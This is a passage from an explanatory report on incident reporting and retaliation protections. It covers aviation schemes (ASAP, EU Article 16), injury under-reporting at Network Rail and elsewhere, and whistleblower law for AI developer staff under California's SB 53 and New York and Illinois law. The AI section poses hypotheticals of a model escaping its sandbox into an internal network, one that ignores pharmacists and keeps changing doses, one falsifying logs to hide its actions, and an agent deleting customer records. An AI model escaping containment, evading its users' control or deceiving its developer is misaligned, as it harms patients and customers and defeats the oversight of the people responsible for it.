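The pilot's airline may also have an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), run under an agreement with the FAA and usually a union. Under the rules in FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), her report goes to a committee of three: a manager, an employee representative and an FAA inspector. They decide by consensus, meaning that each can accept the result even if they would have chosen a different one. If they cannot agree about an apparent violation, the inspector decides. Since 2018 federal law has presumed that an ASAP report is acceptable, though the committee can still exclude it.

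If the committee accepts the report, the FAA takes no action against the pilot. The committee may ask her to do some training, which should not appear in her personnel file. If she fails to complete it, the committee excludes her report and refers the event to the FAA.

The committee must exclude reckless or intentional violations, events outside the employee's work, and reports that seem to involve what the FAA calls the "Big Five": crime, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification. It may also exclude a mistake that the same person has made before, if the committee has already tried to correct the cause.

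The airline may not use any part of her report to discipline her, even if the committee excludes the report, unless the exclusion is for one of the Big Five. The airline may still act on what it learns independently. This rule would have helped the conductor. American courts disagree about whether a railway may punish a breach it discovered only through an injury report, but an airline with an ASAP has agreed in advance not to.

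The programme also has a sensible rule for late reports. The committee can take lateness into account if the FAA has other evidence of the event, but must ignore it if the report is the only source. In the second case, the airline would never have heard about the event if the pilot had stayed quiet because of a missed deadline.

ASAP gives her less certainty than NASA does because she has to report before the committee decides whether she was reckless. If it decides she was, the FAA cannot rely on her account, but it can use the date, the flight number and the apparent violation to start its own investigation, in which case she would have been better off saying nothing. Her report can also expose a colleague. If it suggests her co-pilot broke a rule too, the committee can invite him to submit his own report, and if he ignores the invitation, the matter goes to the FAA.

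Airlines do not have to run an ASAP, and any party can withdraw from one at any time. However, 14 CFR Part 5 requires airlines to have a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards. Section 5.21 requires one policy on what employees must report and another that defines unacceptable behaviour and the conditions for discipline. According to FAA (2025), a May 2024 amendment extended Part 5 to charter and commuter operators and to commercial air tours.

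Part 5 requires the airline to define unacceptable behaviour but lets it decide what to include. An airline could list failure to "maintain situational awareness", the kind of vague rule Fairfax warned about at OSHA. A pilot who reported setting the wrong altitude would then be admitting to a disciplinary offence.

### Article 16 of the European regulation

In Europe, the law itself sets the limits of immunity. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* covers both the incidents that aviation staff must report and those they report voluntarily. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU, and its version of Article 16, *Protection of the information source*, puts the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) in charge of enforcement.

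Under paragraph 9, staff who report, or whom a report mentions, must not suffer "any prejudice by their employer" on the basis of the information in the report. This goes further than the Employment Rights Act, under which an employer can argue that it punished the mistake and not the disclosure. That argument does not help an airline that knows about the altitude error only from the pilot's report, because punishing her for the error uses the information she supplied. The paragraph also protects her co-pilot, so she can report without getting him into trouble. "Any prejudice" probably also covers a lost bonus.

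Paragraph 10 has two exceptions. The first is wilful misconduct. For the second, the employer seems to need to show that the person had a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and profoundly failed to take the care that the situation evidently required. The conduct must also have caused foreseeable damage to a person or property, or seriously compromised aviation safety. Switching off a terrain warning because it was annoying, and then continuing to descend through cloud, would probably qualify, but setting the wrong altitude by mistake would not.

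The exceptions follow from the regulation's definition of just culture, which CAA (2016) quotes in a presentation. Under a just culture, organisations do not punish people for decisions that are "commensurate with their experience and training", but they do not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. A new co-pilot may therefore get more latitude than a captain with 20 years' experience. According to a declaration published by the European Union Agency for Railways (2022), organisations should also judge the person's conduct, not the outcome of the event. The programme at Dilworth Mine judged outcomes instead, since a careless miner got no mark unless he was hurt.

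Under paragraph 11, each organisation must consult its staff representatives and then write internal rules on how it will apply these principles. According to an earlier declaration (UKFSC, 2015), the rules should cover who takes part in deciding that someone's behaviour was unacceptable. The CAA can ask to see the rules before they take effect, so it could question a bad policy before anyone has lost money under it, which nothing in the Employment Rights Act allows. Staff can also complain to the CAA if their employer breaks the article.

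The table applies the three schemes to different conduct by a pilot, assuming that no accident followed.

| What the pilot reports | NASA's system | ASAP | Article 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She misread an altitude | No FAA penalty if she meets the four conditions | Perhaps training; the airline may not use her report to discipline her | The airline may not penalise her on the basis of the report |
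| She knowingly skipped a required check | The FAA may not use the report, but can penalise her if it finds out independently | The committee excludes the report and the FAA may investigate; the airline still may not use the report | Probably no protection, because the misconduct was wilful |
| She flew while drunk, which is a crime | NASA sends the report to the authorities with her name | The FAA and the airline may both use the report | Almost certainly no protection |

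### Pay and reporting at Boeing

A company can promise not to discipline employees who report safety incidents and still let their managers punish them in less visible ways. Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, conducted over 250 interviews and published its report in February 2024.

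The panel paid particular attention to Boeing employees who check the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. These engineers may have to tell their own employer that a design does not meet the rules. Boeing had reorganised their management to make them more independent, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers who handled concerns still had power over pay, and the panel concluded that retaliation remained possible through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. Some interviewees doubted that Boeing's reporting channels would protect them.

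The panel described an opportunity for retaliation but did not establish that a particular manager had used it. The opportunity is still serious, because a poor pay rise is much harder than a suspension to trace to a report. If an engineer on $120,000 gets a rise of 1% instead of 3%, she loses $2,400 a year for as long as she stays, and she may never learn what her colleagues got. A policy that promises no discipline for reporting might not cover a smaller pay rise.

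Confidentiality is a better safeguard, because a manager who does not know about a report cannot punish anyone for it. Under Article 16, an organisation may only share names outside the staff designated to handle reports when an investigation absolutely requires it. NASA removes the names altogether. Neither method works well in a small team, whether at an aircraft maker or an AI developer, if the manager can guess who was there. In that case the employer has to have someone else make or check the pay decision.

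### Whether immunity excuses carelessness

The obvious objection to these schemes is that people take more care when they can be punished for mistakes. A pilot who knows that filing a report will save her from suspension may be less careful about setting her altitude. Immunity could also allow a dangerous pilot to keep flying.

Pilots have other reasons to be careful, since they are on the aircraft too. The schemes also withhold protection from the worst conduct, and the FAA's waiver excludes even some conduct that is not deliberate. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which the NTSB, which hears pilots' appeals, held that a pilot did not qualify because his conduct, though not deliberate, was not inadvertent either. A federal court had explained in *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982) that someone who turns suddenly and knocks over a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who puts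 the cup on the very edge of the table has not, even if she did not mean to spill it.

The worry about dangerous pilots is a stronger objection to NASA's system than to ASAP. NASA cannot send a pilot for retraining once it has deleted her name, and it does not tell the FAA who she is. An ASAP committee knows who reported and can require retraining or a new examination. But some pilots will tell NASA things they would not tell a committee that includes their manager and an FAA inspector, so it makes sense to have both systems.

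Even if immunity does make people somewhat less careful, it can still reduce accidents. Suppose an airline that punishes mistakes has 90 of them a year and hears about 18, while under immunity it would have 100 and hear about 80. If each report prevents r later mistakes on average, immunity leaves the airline with fewer mistakes when

100 − 80r < 90 − 18r, or r > 10/62 ≈ 0.16.

Immunity is then the better policy if about one report in six prevents another mistake. The numbers are invented, but the choice does depend on whether anyone acts on the reports. NASA has issued about 8,150 safety alerts, or one for every 280 reports, though a single alert can help many crews. In 2023 one led the FAA to find that two of its charts showed aircraft circling in different directions while waiting near the same radio beacon. Any number of pilots could have circled the wrong way. The FAA said it would correct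 the charts.

### Whether reporting rose

The growth of ASRS shows that people will report their own mistakes in very large numbers when they have this protection, but not how much of the growth is due to the protection, which the FAA offered from the start. Reporting is also easier now that NASA accepts reports online and some airlines forward their ASAP reports to it automatically. The number of reports also depends on the number of flights. It fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and was almost back to its 2019 level by 2023. NASA warns that its figures partly reflect how willing people are to report and how many know about the system.

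An evaluation for the European Commission (2021) found that Regulation 376/2014 had increased reports of safety events. But the regulation also requires staff to report many kinds of incident, and that duty could explain the increase just as well as the protections in Article 16. The evaluation also found that some member states had not yet designated a body to protect reporters.

Reports can also fall while a scheme is still running. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) projected that the US Air Force's ASAP for transport and tanker crews would receive 543 reports in the 2025 fiscal year, 21% fewer than the 688 of the year before. At the charter operators covered by the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The Foundation thought that winter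 weather and better safety explained part of the fall, but that some people might have stopped reporting.

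## Checking whether staff have stopped reporting

The Air Charter Safety Foundation could not say how much of the fall in reports was due to fewer incidents, and any employer that counts incidents has the same difficulty. The number of reports equals the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report. If a factory has 100 injuries a year and staff report half of them, its records show 50. If the factory then halves its injuries and persuades everyone to report, the records still show 50. Consol's falling injury figures at Dilworth Mine could also have reflected fewer injuries, less reporting or both.

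### Incentives, discipline and reporting

Most studies of how incentives affect reporting have relied on asking workers. Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues surveyed 1,020 apprentice carpenters around St Louis and Chicago for *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (2013). The apprentices answered anonymously in their training classrooms, and 85% of those approached took part. Only 46% said that workers on their current site reported injuries all or most of the time. The table shows how that share varied with the site's policies.

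| Policy on the apprentice's current site | Injuries usually reported, sites with the policy | Injuries usually reported, other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline, or threats of it, for being injured | 24% | 48% |
| Discipline for failing to report an injury | 48% | 46% |
| Rewards to individuals for having no injury | 56% | 45% |
| Rewards to crews for few reported injuries | 57% | 46% |
| Rewards to supervisors for few reported injuries | 47% | 47% |

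Disciplinary policies were associated with much less reporting. Only 70 of these apprentices worked under one, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. Rewards for individuals and crews were associated with slightly more reporting, the opposite of what critics of bonuses would expect.

Lipscomb and colleagues did not conclude that prizes encourage honesty. Sites with rewards were also more likely to have safety coaching, and the sample was too small to separate their effects. The apprentices were describing their colleagues' behaviour, and may not have known about injuries that colleagues hid. In written comments, one carpenter said prizes made people try harder to be safe, while another described the attitude on incentive sites as "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days."

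GAO looked for stronger evidence for its 2012 report and found little. It identified 26 sound studies of workplace safety. Six of these evaluated incentive programmes, and two measured the effect on reporting. Neither found an effect. One surveyed nurses in two states about rate-based programmes, and the other concerned rewards for safe behaviour, which give workers no obvious reason to hide an injury. Both relied on what workers believed about reporting.

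Three of the six studies found that incentives reduced injury rates, but unreported injuries would also have lowered the recorded rates. Two of the three combined rate-based programmes with rewards for safe behaviour. The third examined the two separately and found that only rewards for safe behaviour were associated with fewer injuries.

There is better evidence that incentives change how people work. *Evaluating the effects of safety incentives on worker safety behavior control* (2024) cites several studies in which incentives improved safety behaviour. Most found that money worked better than other rewards, though the effect faded over time. An observer can see whether a worker is wearing a harness without relying on a report.

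Probst and Graso (2013), in *Pressure to produce = pressure to reduce accident reporting?*, found that employees who felt under heavy production pressure had more accidents and reported fewer of them. This correlation cannot prove that the pressure caused the underreporting, but it suggests that an employer that speeds up work could see its records improve while more people get hurt.

Minor injuries are probably the first that workers stop reporting. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, a 2023 review, lists seven studies in which workers did not report an injury because it seemed minor or part of the job. GAO cites research by Morantz and Mas at a large retail chain, where drug tests after accidents seemed to discourage reports of minor injuries that were easy to hide. A broken leg is much harder to hide, and British investigators used this difference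 to estimate how many injuries were missing from a railway's records.

### Missing injuries at Network Rail

Network Rail runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure. The law required it to report major injuries, such as most broken bones, and lost-time injuries, which then meant those that kept someone from their full normal duties for more than three days. In April 2010 the Office of Rail Regulation pointed out that the company and its contractors were reporting only about one lost-time injury for every major one, down from about three five years earlier.

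Network Rail's directors had credited a fall in the accident rate to their own safety measures, such as better gloves and a ban on Stanley knives for stripping cables. After the regulator and the Unite union raised concerns, the company's chairman asked the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry body, to investigate. RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) gives these ratios of lost-time to major injuries. Most injuries in Maintenance were to Network Rail's own staff, while most in Infrastructure Projects were to contractors' staff.

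| Year | Maintenance | Infrastructure Projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 2006/07 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 2007/08 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 2008/09 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 2009/10 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Part of 2010/11, after a new briefing on the rules | 2.9 | 2.5 |

To estimate the shortfall, RSSB assumed there should have been three lost-time injuries for every major injury, based on the company's earlier records, figures from similar industries and the recovery after the briefing. It then multiplied the number of major injuries by three and subtracted the recorded lost-time injuries. Using ratios between 2.7 and 3, it estimated that 500 to 600 lost-time injuries were missing over five years, or 37% to 42% of the true total for the two divisions.

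The estimate depends heavily on the chosen ratio. Construction firms reported only about two lost-time injuries for each major one, and much of the contractors' work was presumably similar to construction. Infrastructure Projects had 40 to 60 major injuries a year, so lowering the ratio from 3 to 2 would remove 200 to 300 injuries from its five-year shortfall of about 480. That would still leave about 180 to 280 injuries missing, and construction firms probably under-reported too.

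Better gloves could have lowered the ratio without anyone hiding anything, as the directors suggested, because they prevent cut hands but not broken legs. However, the ratio rose again within months of the new briefing, when staff were presumably still wearing the gloves.

RSSB concluded that most of the under-reporting was deliberate. It interviewed 81 people and opened a confidential line, which 40 contacted. They described staff who kept quiet for fear of losing overtime or being picked for redundancy, managers who pressured staff not to report, and contractors with an unwritten policy against reporting. These people were not a representative sample, and those who contacted the line were likely to have a complaint. But some line managers had withheld the leaflet advertising the line, which suggests that they may have had something to hide.

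Several targets gave people a reason to hide injuries. From October 2007 Network Rail ranked its 40 maintenance units in a safety league table, and managers in the bottom ten had to explain themselves to a director. In 2009/10 an average unit of 430 staff lost 4,300 points if it lost a certificate for 365 accident-free days because of a lost-time injury. A manager whose team had a reportable injury had to travel to London to see the director, and some managers considered the journey alone a good reason not to report.

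The timing fits the league table reasonably well for Maintenance, where the ratio fell most after 2007. But the table did not rank contractors, who accounted for most of the missing injuries and whose ratio was already low in 2005/06. Contractors instead had accident-rate targets and believed they could lose work if they missed them. American manufacturers may feel similar pressure. GAO estimated that 38% of those whose customers asked for their injury rates before signing a contract had rate-based programmes, compared with 13% of those whose customers did not.

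RSSB blamed the under-reporting on numerical targets combined with a culture in which people were afraid to report. It did not think Network Rail's cash bonuses were a significant cause, because the company did not calculate them directly from accident rates.

The 2010 recovery is the closest thing here to a before-and-after test. Network Rail briefed everyone again on what to report, checked accident reports more closely, and removed the accident penalties and certificates from the league table. It made these changes at about the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. But the contractors' ratio quadrupled even though they had never been in the table and still had accident-rate targets, so the briefing and checks probably helped a good deal.

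In six four-week periods before the changes, Network Rail recorded 835 minor injuries and classed 32 of them as reportable to the regulator. In the same periods a year later, it recorded 801 and classed 82 as reportable. The total hardly changed, so much of the rise in reportable injuries seems to have come from classifying recorded injuries correctly rather than from workers reporting injuries they would once have hidden. An employer that counted only total injuries would have missed the misclassification.

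### Comparing minor and severe events

Suppose a bus company records 100 minor injuries and 5 severe ones in a year. It then introduces a bonus for low injury numbers, and the next year it records 40 minor injuries and 5 severe ones. The number of recorded minor injuries for each severe one has fallen from 20 to 8. If minor and severe injuries have the same causes and the company hears of every severe one, about 100 minor injuries probably happened in the second year too, and the records are missing about 60.

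But five severe injuries a year is a small number. Suppose the bonus made every kind of injury 60% less frequent and nobody hid any. Each severe injury in the two years would then have a 0.4/1.4, or 29%, chance of falling in the second year, and the chance that at least five of the ten would fall in that year is about 13%. The unchanged severe count is therefore evidence against a real improvement, but the company cannot rule one out. If there had been 50 severe injuries in each year, luck would be a very unlikely explanation.

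The company may also have prevented minor injuries without affecting severe ones, as Network Rail's directors thought they had, or changed its definition of a minor injury. Even if 60 injuries are missing, the company cannot tell from the figures whether staff hid them, supervisors reclassified them, or the bonus was the reason, so the figures justify investigating further but not disciplining anyone.

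If staff were reporting freely before the bonus, the company's own ratio of minor to major injuries from that period is a better guide than the standard ratio some safety managers would use. The best-known standard ratio comes from H. W. Heinrich, who proposed in the 1930s that there are 29 minor injuries for every major one. His figures came from accident records that nobody can now check, and a 1969 study of 1.75 million accidents put the number at 9.8.

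Severe injuries can also be missing from a company's reports. A Network Rail review found that its internal safety reports had left out 75 of 523 major injuries, mostly because of misclassification. If a company omits the same proportion of severe and minor injuries, the ratio between them stays the same and the check won't detect the omissions.

A high ratio of minor to serious injuries can be a sign that staff are still reporting. Lipscomb and colleagues describe a large university building project in Colorado that rewarded workers and supervisors for having few injuries but penalised them for not reporting injuries. The project recorded many minor injuries and very few serious ones, so the rewards do not seem to have stopped people reporting.

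### Matching reports with other records

The bus company could also compare its injury reports with its clinic's records. Suppose the clinic treated 50 work injuries in the bonus year, and 20 of them were among the company's 40 reports. The company received reports of 40% of the injuries the clinic treated. If it received reports of the same share of all injuries, there were 40/0.4 = 100 injuries in total, which matches the earlier estimate but uses different evidence.

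This method, called capture-recapture, probably gives too low a total, because someone who wants to hide an injury will also avoid the company clinic. One miner at Dilworth said he would go to his own doctor. The 30 injuries that the clinic treated but nobody reported are still real cases that the company can learn from. Medical records are private, so the clinic or an outside auditor should do the matching and give managers only the totals.

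OSHA used a similar method when it audited employers' injury logs from 2009, comparing them with medical records and interviewing workers. By October 2011 it had inspected 264 worksites, and almost half had errors that affected the injury rate OSHA uses to choose workplaces for inspection. Many were innocent mistakes, such as miscounting the days someone was off work, so a mismatch does not prove that anyone hid an injury.

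An employer can also compare its own records with those of its contractors. RSSB describes a 2009 study that collected 3,316 incidents from the databases of eight railway contractors. Only a third of them were in the industry's central system, though most of the rest should have been.

Old records are much less useful if nobody wrote down the details at the time. Network Rail reviewed five years of its own records and found only 76 more lost-time injuries than it had published, while RSSB estimated 500 to 600. An employer that suspects a problem should start matching records straight away.

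Near misses leave no medical record, but a machine may log an emergency stop, and a workshop may repair a bent guard rail. If a depot's machines log 30 emergency stops in a month and staff report two near misses, a manager should find out what happened in the other 28 cases. Most may be harmless. Comparing the number of reports with another company's is cruder but sometimes informative. RailStaff's *…a handful of rules together with the right Safety Culture* (2012) says that Network Rail received about 1,200 near-miss or close-call reports in 2011, while Shell received around 35,000 a year. Shell was larger, but nowhere near 29 times larger.

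### Asking staff whether they would report

A survey can reach employees whose incidents never appear in any record, and OSHA suggests measuring employees' willingness to report as one precaution for bonus schemes. The wording of the questions matters, because asking only about fear can make reporting seem more common than it is. In the carpenters' survey, 64% said they could report an injury without worrying about their job, but only 46% said that injuries on their site usually got reported.

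It is better to ask employees whether they were hurt in the past year, whether they reported it and, if not, why. The company can then compare the answers with its records. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* describes a Korean semiconductor company whose clinic was managing 445 employees with severe or persistent pain in 2016, far fewer than a staff survey suggested. The study recommends investigating departments with unusually few cases as well as those with unusually many.

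Staff who hide injuries may also give reassuring answers to a survey. Keiser and Payne (2019), in *Are employee surveys biased?*, point out that researchers had long known workers under-report injuries but had not directly tested whether they also describe their workplace as safer than it is. It should help to make the survey anonymous and to have someone outside the company send it directly to staff, so that no line manager can hold it back.

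### Reporting around bonus dates

Accidents do not depend on when bonuses are paid, so the number of reports should not change around those dates. Suppose staff normally report four injuries a week, but report only one in the last week before a quarterly bonus and seven in the week after. They are probably delaying three reports until the bonus is paid. If reports only return to four in the week after, staff may never be reporting those three injuries. The company should check several quarters, because one could be a coincidence, and compare them with sites that have no bonus, in case work is quieter at the end of a quarter.

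It can also check whether reports rise after a crew loses its bonus. If the first reported injury of the quarter cancels the payment, the crew loses no more money by reporting a second. A jump in reports at that point suggests that people had been holding back, particularly if some of the reports concern injuries from earlier in the quarter. However, RSSB suggested that people who have already missed a target may lose interest in preventing accidents. If severe injuries rise along with minor ones, the crew may have become less careful, but a rise in minor reports alone more likely means that the crew is reporting more honestly.

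## Which reports by AI developers' staff the law protects

Most of the laws described so far protect people who report injuries and hazards at their own workplace. When an AI model fails, the people in danger are often outside the company, and staff who report the failure depend on newer laws that differ from place to place. Suppose a safety tester at a large AI developer makes three reports to her manager in October 2026:

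1. A hospital uses the company's model to prepare prescriptions. The model has doubled some doses, and three patients are seriously ill.
2. Another model, still in testing, found an open connection out of its sandbox (the closed environment where the company tests it) and reached the company's internal network. An engineer cut it off before it did any damage.
3. The company released a third model without finishing a test that its published safety framework requires.

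In California, the law most clearly protects the third report, although only the first concerns people who got hurt.

### Who SB 53 covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

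The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester qualifies, but a salesman who hears from a hospital about sick patients probably doesn't, though he may know about them before the tester does. The Act does not mention contractors, so an outside tester could not count on its protection either.

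The Act protects the tester if she reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. This includes her manager, and Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the protection for internal reports. The list omits journalists and the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives developers' incident reports and also accepts reports from the public. The Act does not define "federal authority", so she could not be sure that it includes a member of Congress.

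### Catastrophic risks

The tester does not have to be right, but she must have reasonable cause to believe either that what the developer is doing puts the public in "specific and substantial danger" because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act's transparency rules.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

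- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The hospital report falls outside this definition because the model made a mistake and did none of these things. It would fall outside even if the same mistake could kill hundreds of people. The threshold of 50 people is another obstacle. If the model made three patients ill at each of 100 hospitals, a court might count 100 separate incidents instead of one that harmed 300 people.

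But the Act covers risk, so a small incident can support a protected report if it reveals a much larger danger. If the model had gone on changing doses after the pharmacists told it to stop, the tester could argue that it was evading its users' control and might harm far more patients next time.

In her second report, the model did evade its developer's control, but she has to explain how that could lead to more than 50 serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. This would be fairly easy if the model was good at cyberattacks and the company was about to give it access to thousands of customers' systems, but hard if the model only summarised documents. The Act gives no figure for how likely a "material" risk must be, so a 1% chance of a $2 billion loss might qualify. A failure certain to cost $900 million would not, because the damage is below the $1 billion threshold.

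### Critical safety incidents

The Act uses a separate term, critical safety incident, to decide which employees it covers and what developers must report to the state. The definition for developers' reports includes four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
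- a developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last can be a near miss, because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. But it excludes deception during tests designed to provoke deception. The model in the second report used an open connection, which isn't obviously deceptive. If it had falsified its logs during ordinary work to hide what it was doing, the company might have had to report the incident.

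A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. These deadlines can make it harder for employees who report early to get protection. Suppose the hospital's model really was out of control, so that the patients' illness was a critical safety incident, but the danger has passed. If the company misses the 15-day deadline, it breaks the Act, and an employee who reports this is protected. On the first day the company has not yet missed the deadline, so an employee who reports the incident then has to show a catastrophic danger instead.

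The Act directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, so a court could avoid penalising an employee for reporting promptly, but she would have to rely on the court to interpret it that way.

### Breaches of a published framework

The third report qualifies for protection much more easily. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. If the company skipped a test that its framework requires, it violated state law. The tester does not have to show that anybody was in danger.

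A smaller frontier developer has no duty to publish a framework, so breaking a voluntary one would not in itself violate this part of the Act. Even a required framework only has to cover catastrophic risks. If a company breaks a separate published promise, such as one about how its chatbot responds to teenagers, an employee who reports the breach needs some other legal basis for protection.

The wording of a large developer's framework can therefore affect how many reports about near misses the law protects. If the framework promises to investigate every escape from a sandbox within a week and managers ignore one, an employee can report a violation without proving that 50 people might have died. If it promises only to "monitor risks appropriately", she will find it much harder to identify a violation.

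This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, since a breach can cost up to $1 million. But the framework must still describe how they respond to critical safety incidents and how they manage the risk of models getting around oversight inside the company.

The tester's second report could also be protected if it shows the company has misled the public. A frontier developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. If the company learns of the escape and then announces that its sandbox has held in every test, she can report the false statement.

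### The anonymous channel and the burden of proof

A large frontier developer must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. It must send monthly updates on its investigation to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors each quarter. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

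An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or violation. But the ban on retaliation protects her only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. If her worry is honest but unreasonable, anonymity may be her only protection, and it is weak protection in a small team.

Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers to notify all employees of these rights. The statute requires notice only to covered employees, which the developer can give through workplace notices or an annual written notice. The salesman might therefore never learn about SB 53, although he has some rights under California's general law.

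If the company gives the tester a bad rating after she makes a report the Act protects, she can sue under the same two-stage contributing-factor test as a railway worker, which puts her in a strong position.

The tester can also ask for an injunction while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the injunction. The court must consider the "chilling effect" on other covered employees. This resembles the Mine Commission's interference test, but the tester needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has already broken the section.

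SB 53 also bans any rule, policy or contract that "prevents" a covered employee from making a protected report. A confidentiality agreement that forbids such reports would clearly violate this ban. A policy of withholding bonuses after an incident probably would not, for the same reason as under section 43J in Britain. An employee who reports an incident and loses her bonus can claim retaliation, but the company will say that it withheld the money because of the incident, much as Consol did at Dilworth Mine.

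The penalties for retaliation under SB 53 are small. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts them at $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of the Act. The institute also doubts that reports will achieve much, because the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

### Whether California's general law fills the gap

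Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry, including sales staff as well as testers, and SB 53 leaves it in force. It protects reports to government agencies generally, which should include the Office of Emergency Services. The California Supreme Court confirmed the burden of proof for section 1102.5 claims in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), and it is the same as under SB 53.

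Section 1102.5 protects a report only if the employee reasonably believes that someone has broken a statute, rule or regulation (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5*). The third report meets this condition because SB 53 requires the company to follow its own framework. The hospital report might too, if the company broke a law on medical products or misled the hospital, but a model can make a dangerous mistake without anyone breaking a law.

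The California Department of Industrial Relations also lists unsafe working conditions as a subject of protected reports, but that category concerns employees' own safety. It would cover a technician who reported a faulty robot arm near her desk, but not one who reported a bad prescription.

Some ordinary near misses therefore fall outside both laws. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's records and a backup restores them the same day. Nobody has broken a law or the published framework, and the agent could not plausibly have caused $1 billion of damage. If a manager gives the engineer who reported the deletion a lower performance rating for making the team look bad, neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 is likely to protect the engineer.

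### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and contains no employee protections. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the March 2026 amendment removed a section that would have protected contractors as well as employees. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates the removal to an earlier amendment. The section is not in the final text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

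This matters less than it seems, because section 740 of New York's Labor Law covers dangers as well as violations. It protects an employee who reports an activity, policy or practice of her employer that she reasonably believes "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The hospital report should meet this test if the company is still supplying the faulty model. She would not have to show that 50 people were at risk or that the model had evaded control.

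The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* sets out the other terms. The section covers former employees and individual contractors, and it applies even if reporting dangers is part of someone's job. An employee can report to a supervisor or a public body, which expressly includes Congress. Before going to a public body, she must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip this step in some cases, such as when the public faces imminent and serious danger.

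Her report of the near miss is less certain to be protected. Section 740 protects reports about an activity, policy or practice, and an escape from a sandbox is an event. She would be safer if she also reported that the company routinely tests powerful models with open network connections. Even then, she would need reason to think this practice endangers the public.

The third report will gain protection in New York when the RAISE Act takes effect. Large frontier developers will then have to follow their published frameworks, so a breach will violate state law and section 740 will cover a report of it. New York's burden of proof is less favourable to employees than California's. An employer has a defence if it acted on grounds other than the protected report, and section 740 doesn't require it to prove this by clear and convincing evidence.

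Illinois has copied much of SB 53 in its own bill, SB 315. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, with the approval of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's definition of a covered employee, sets almost the same thresholds and requires the same kind of anonymous channel. It also lets covered employees report to the state agency that receives developers' incident reports, an option California left out.

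The Illinois Act amends the state's Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who reports a violation of the AI law in good faith. The Illinois Act itself has no rule on the burden of proof and creates no right for employees to sue. The Whistleblower Act already protects employees who honestly believe that their employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", so the hospital report could be protected in Illinois today.

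The Illinois requirement to publish and follow a framework begins on 1 January 2028. Before then, a developer that skips a test required by its voluntary framework will not violate that requirement, though from 2027 a false statement about the test could violate the Act. The Act also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public disclosure, but Section 20 deals with employees' reports. Lawmakers presumably meant Section 20, and should clarify this before an employee relies on the exemption.

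Congress could still override parts of these laws, and Cooley notes that the White House has urged it to pre-empt state AI laws. SB 53 already does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. General whistleblower laws such as section 740 would be more likely to remain in force because they do not single out AI.

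### The proposed federal law

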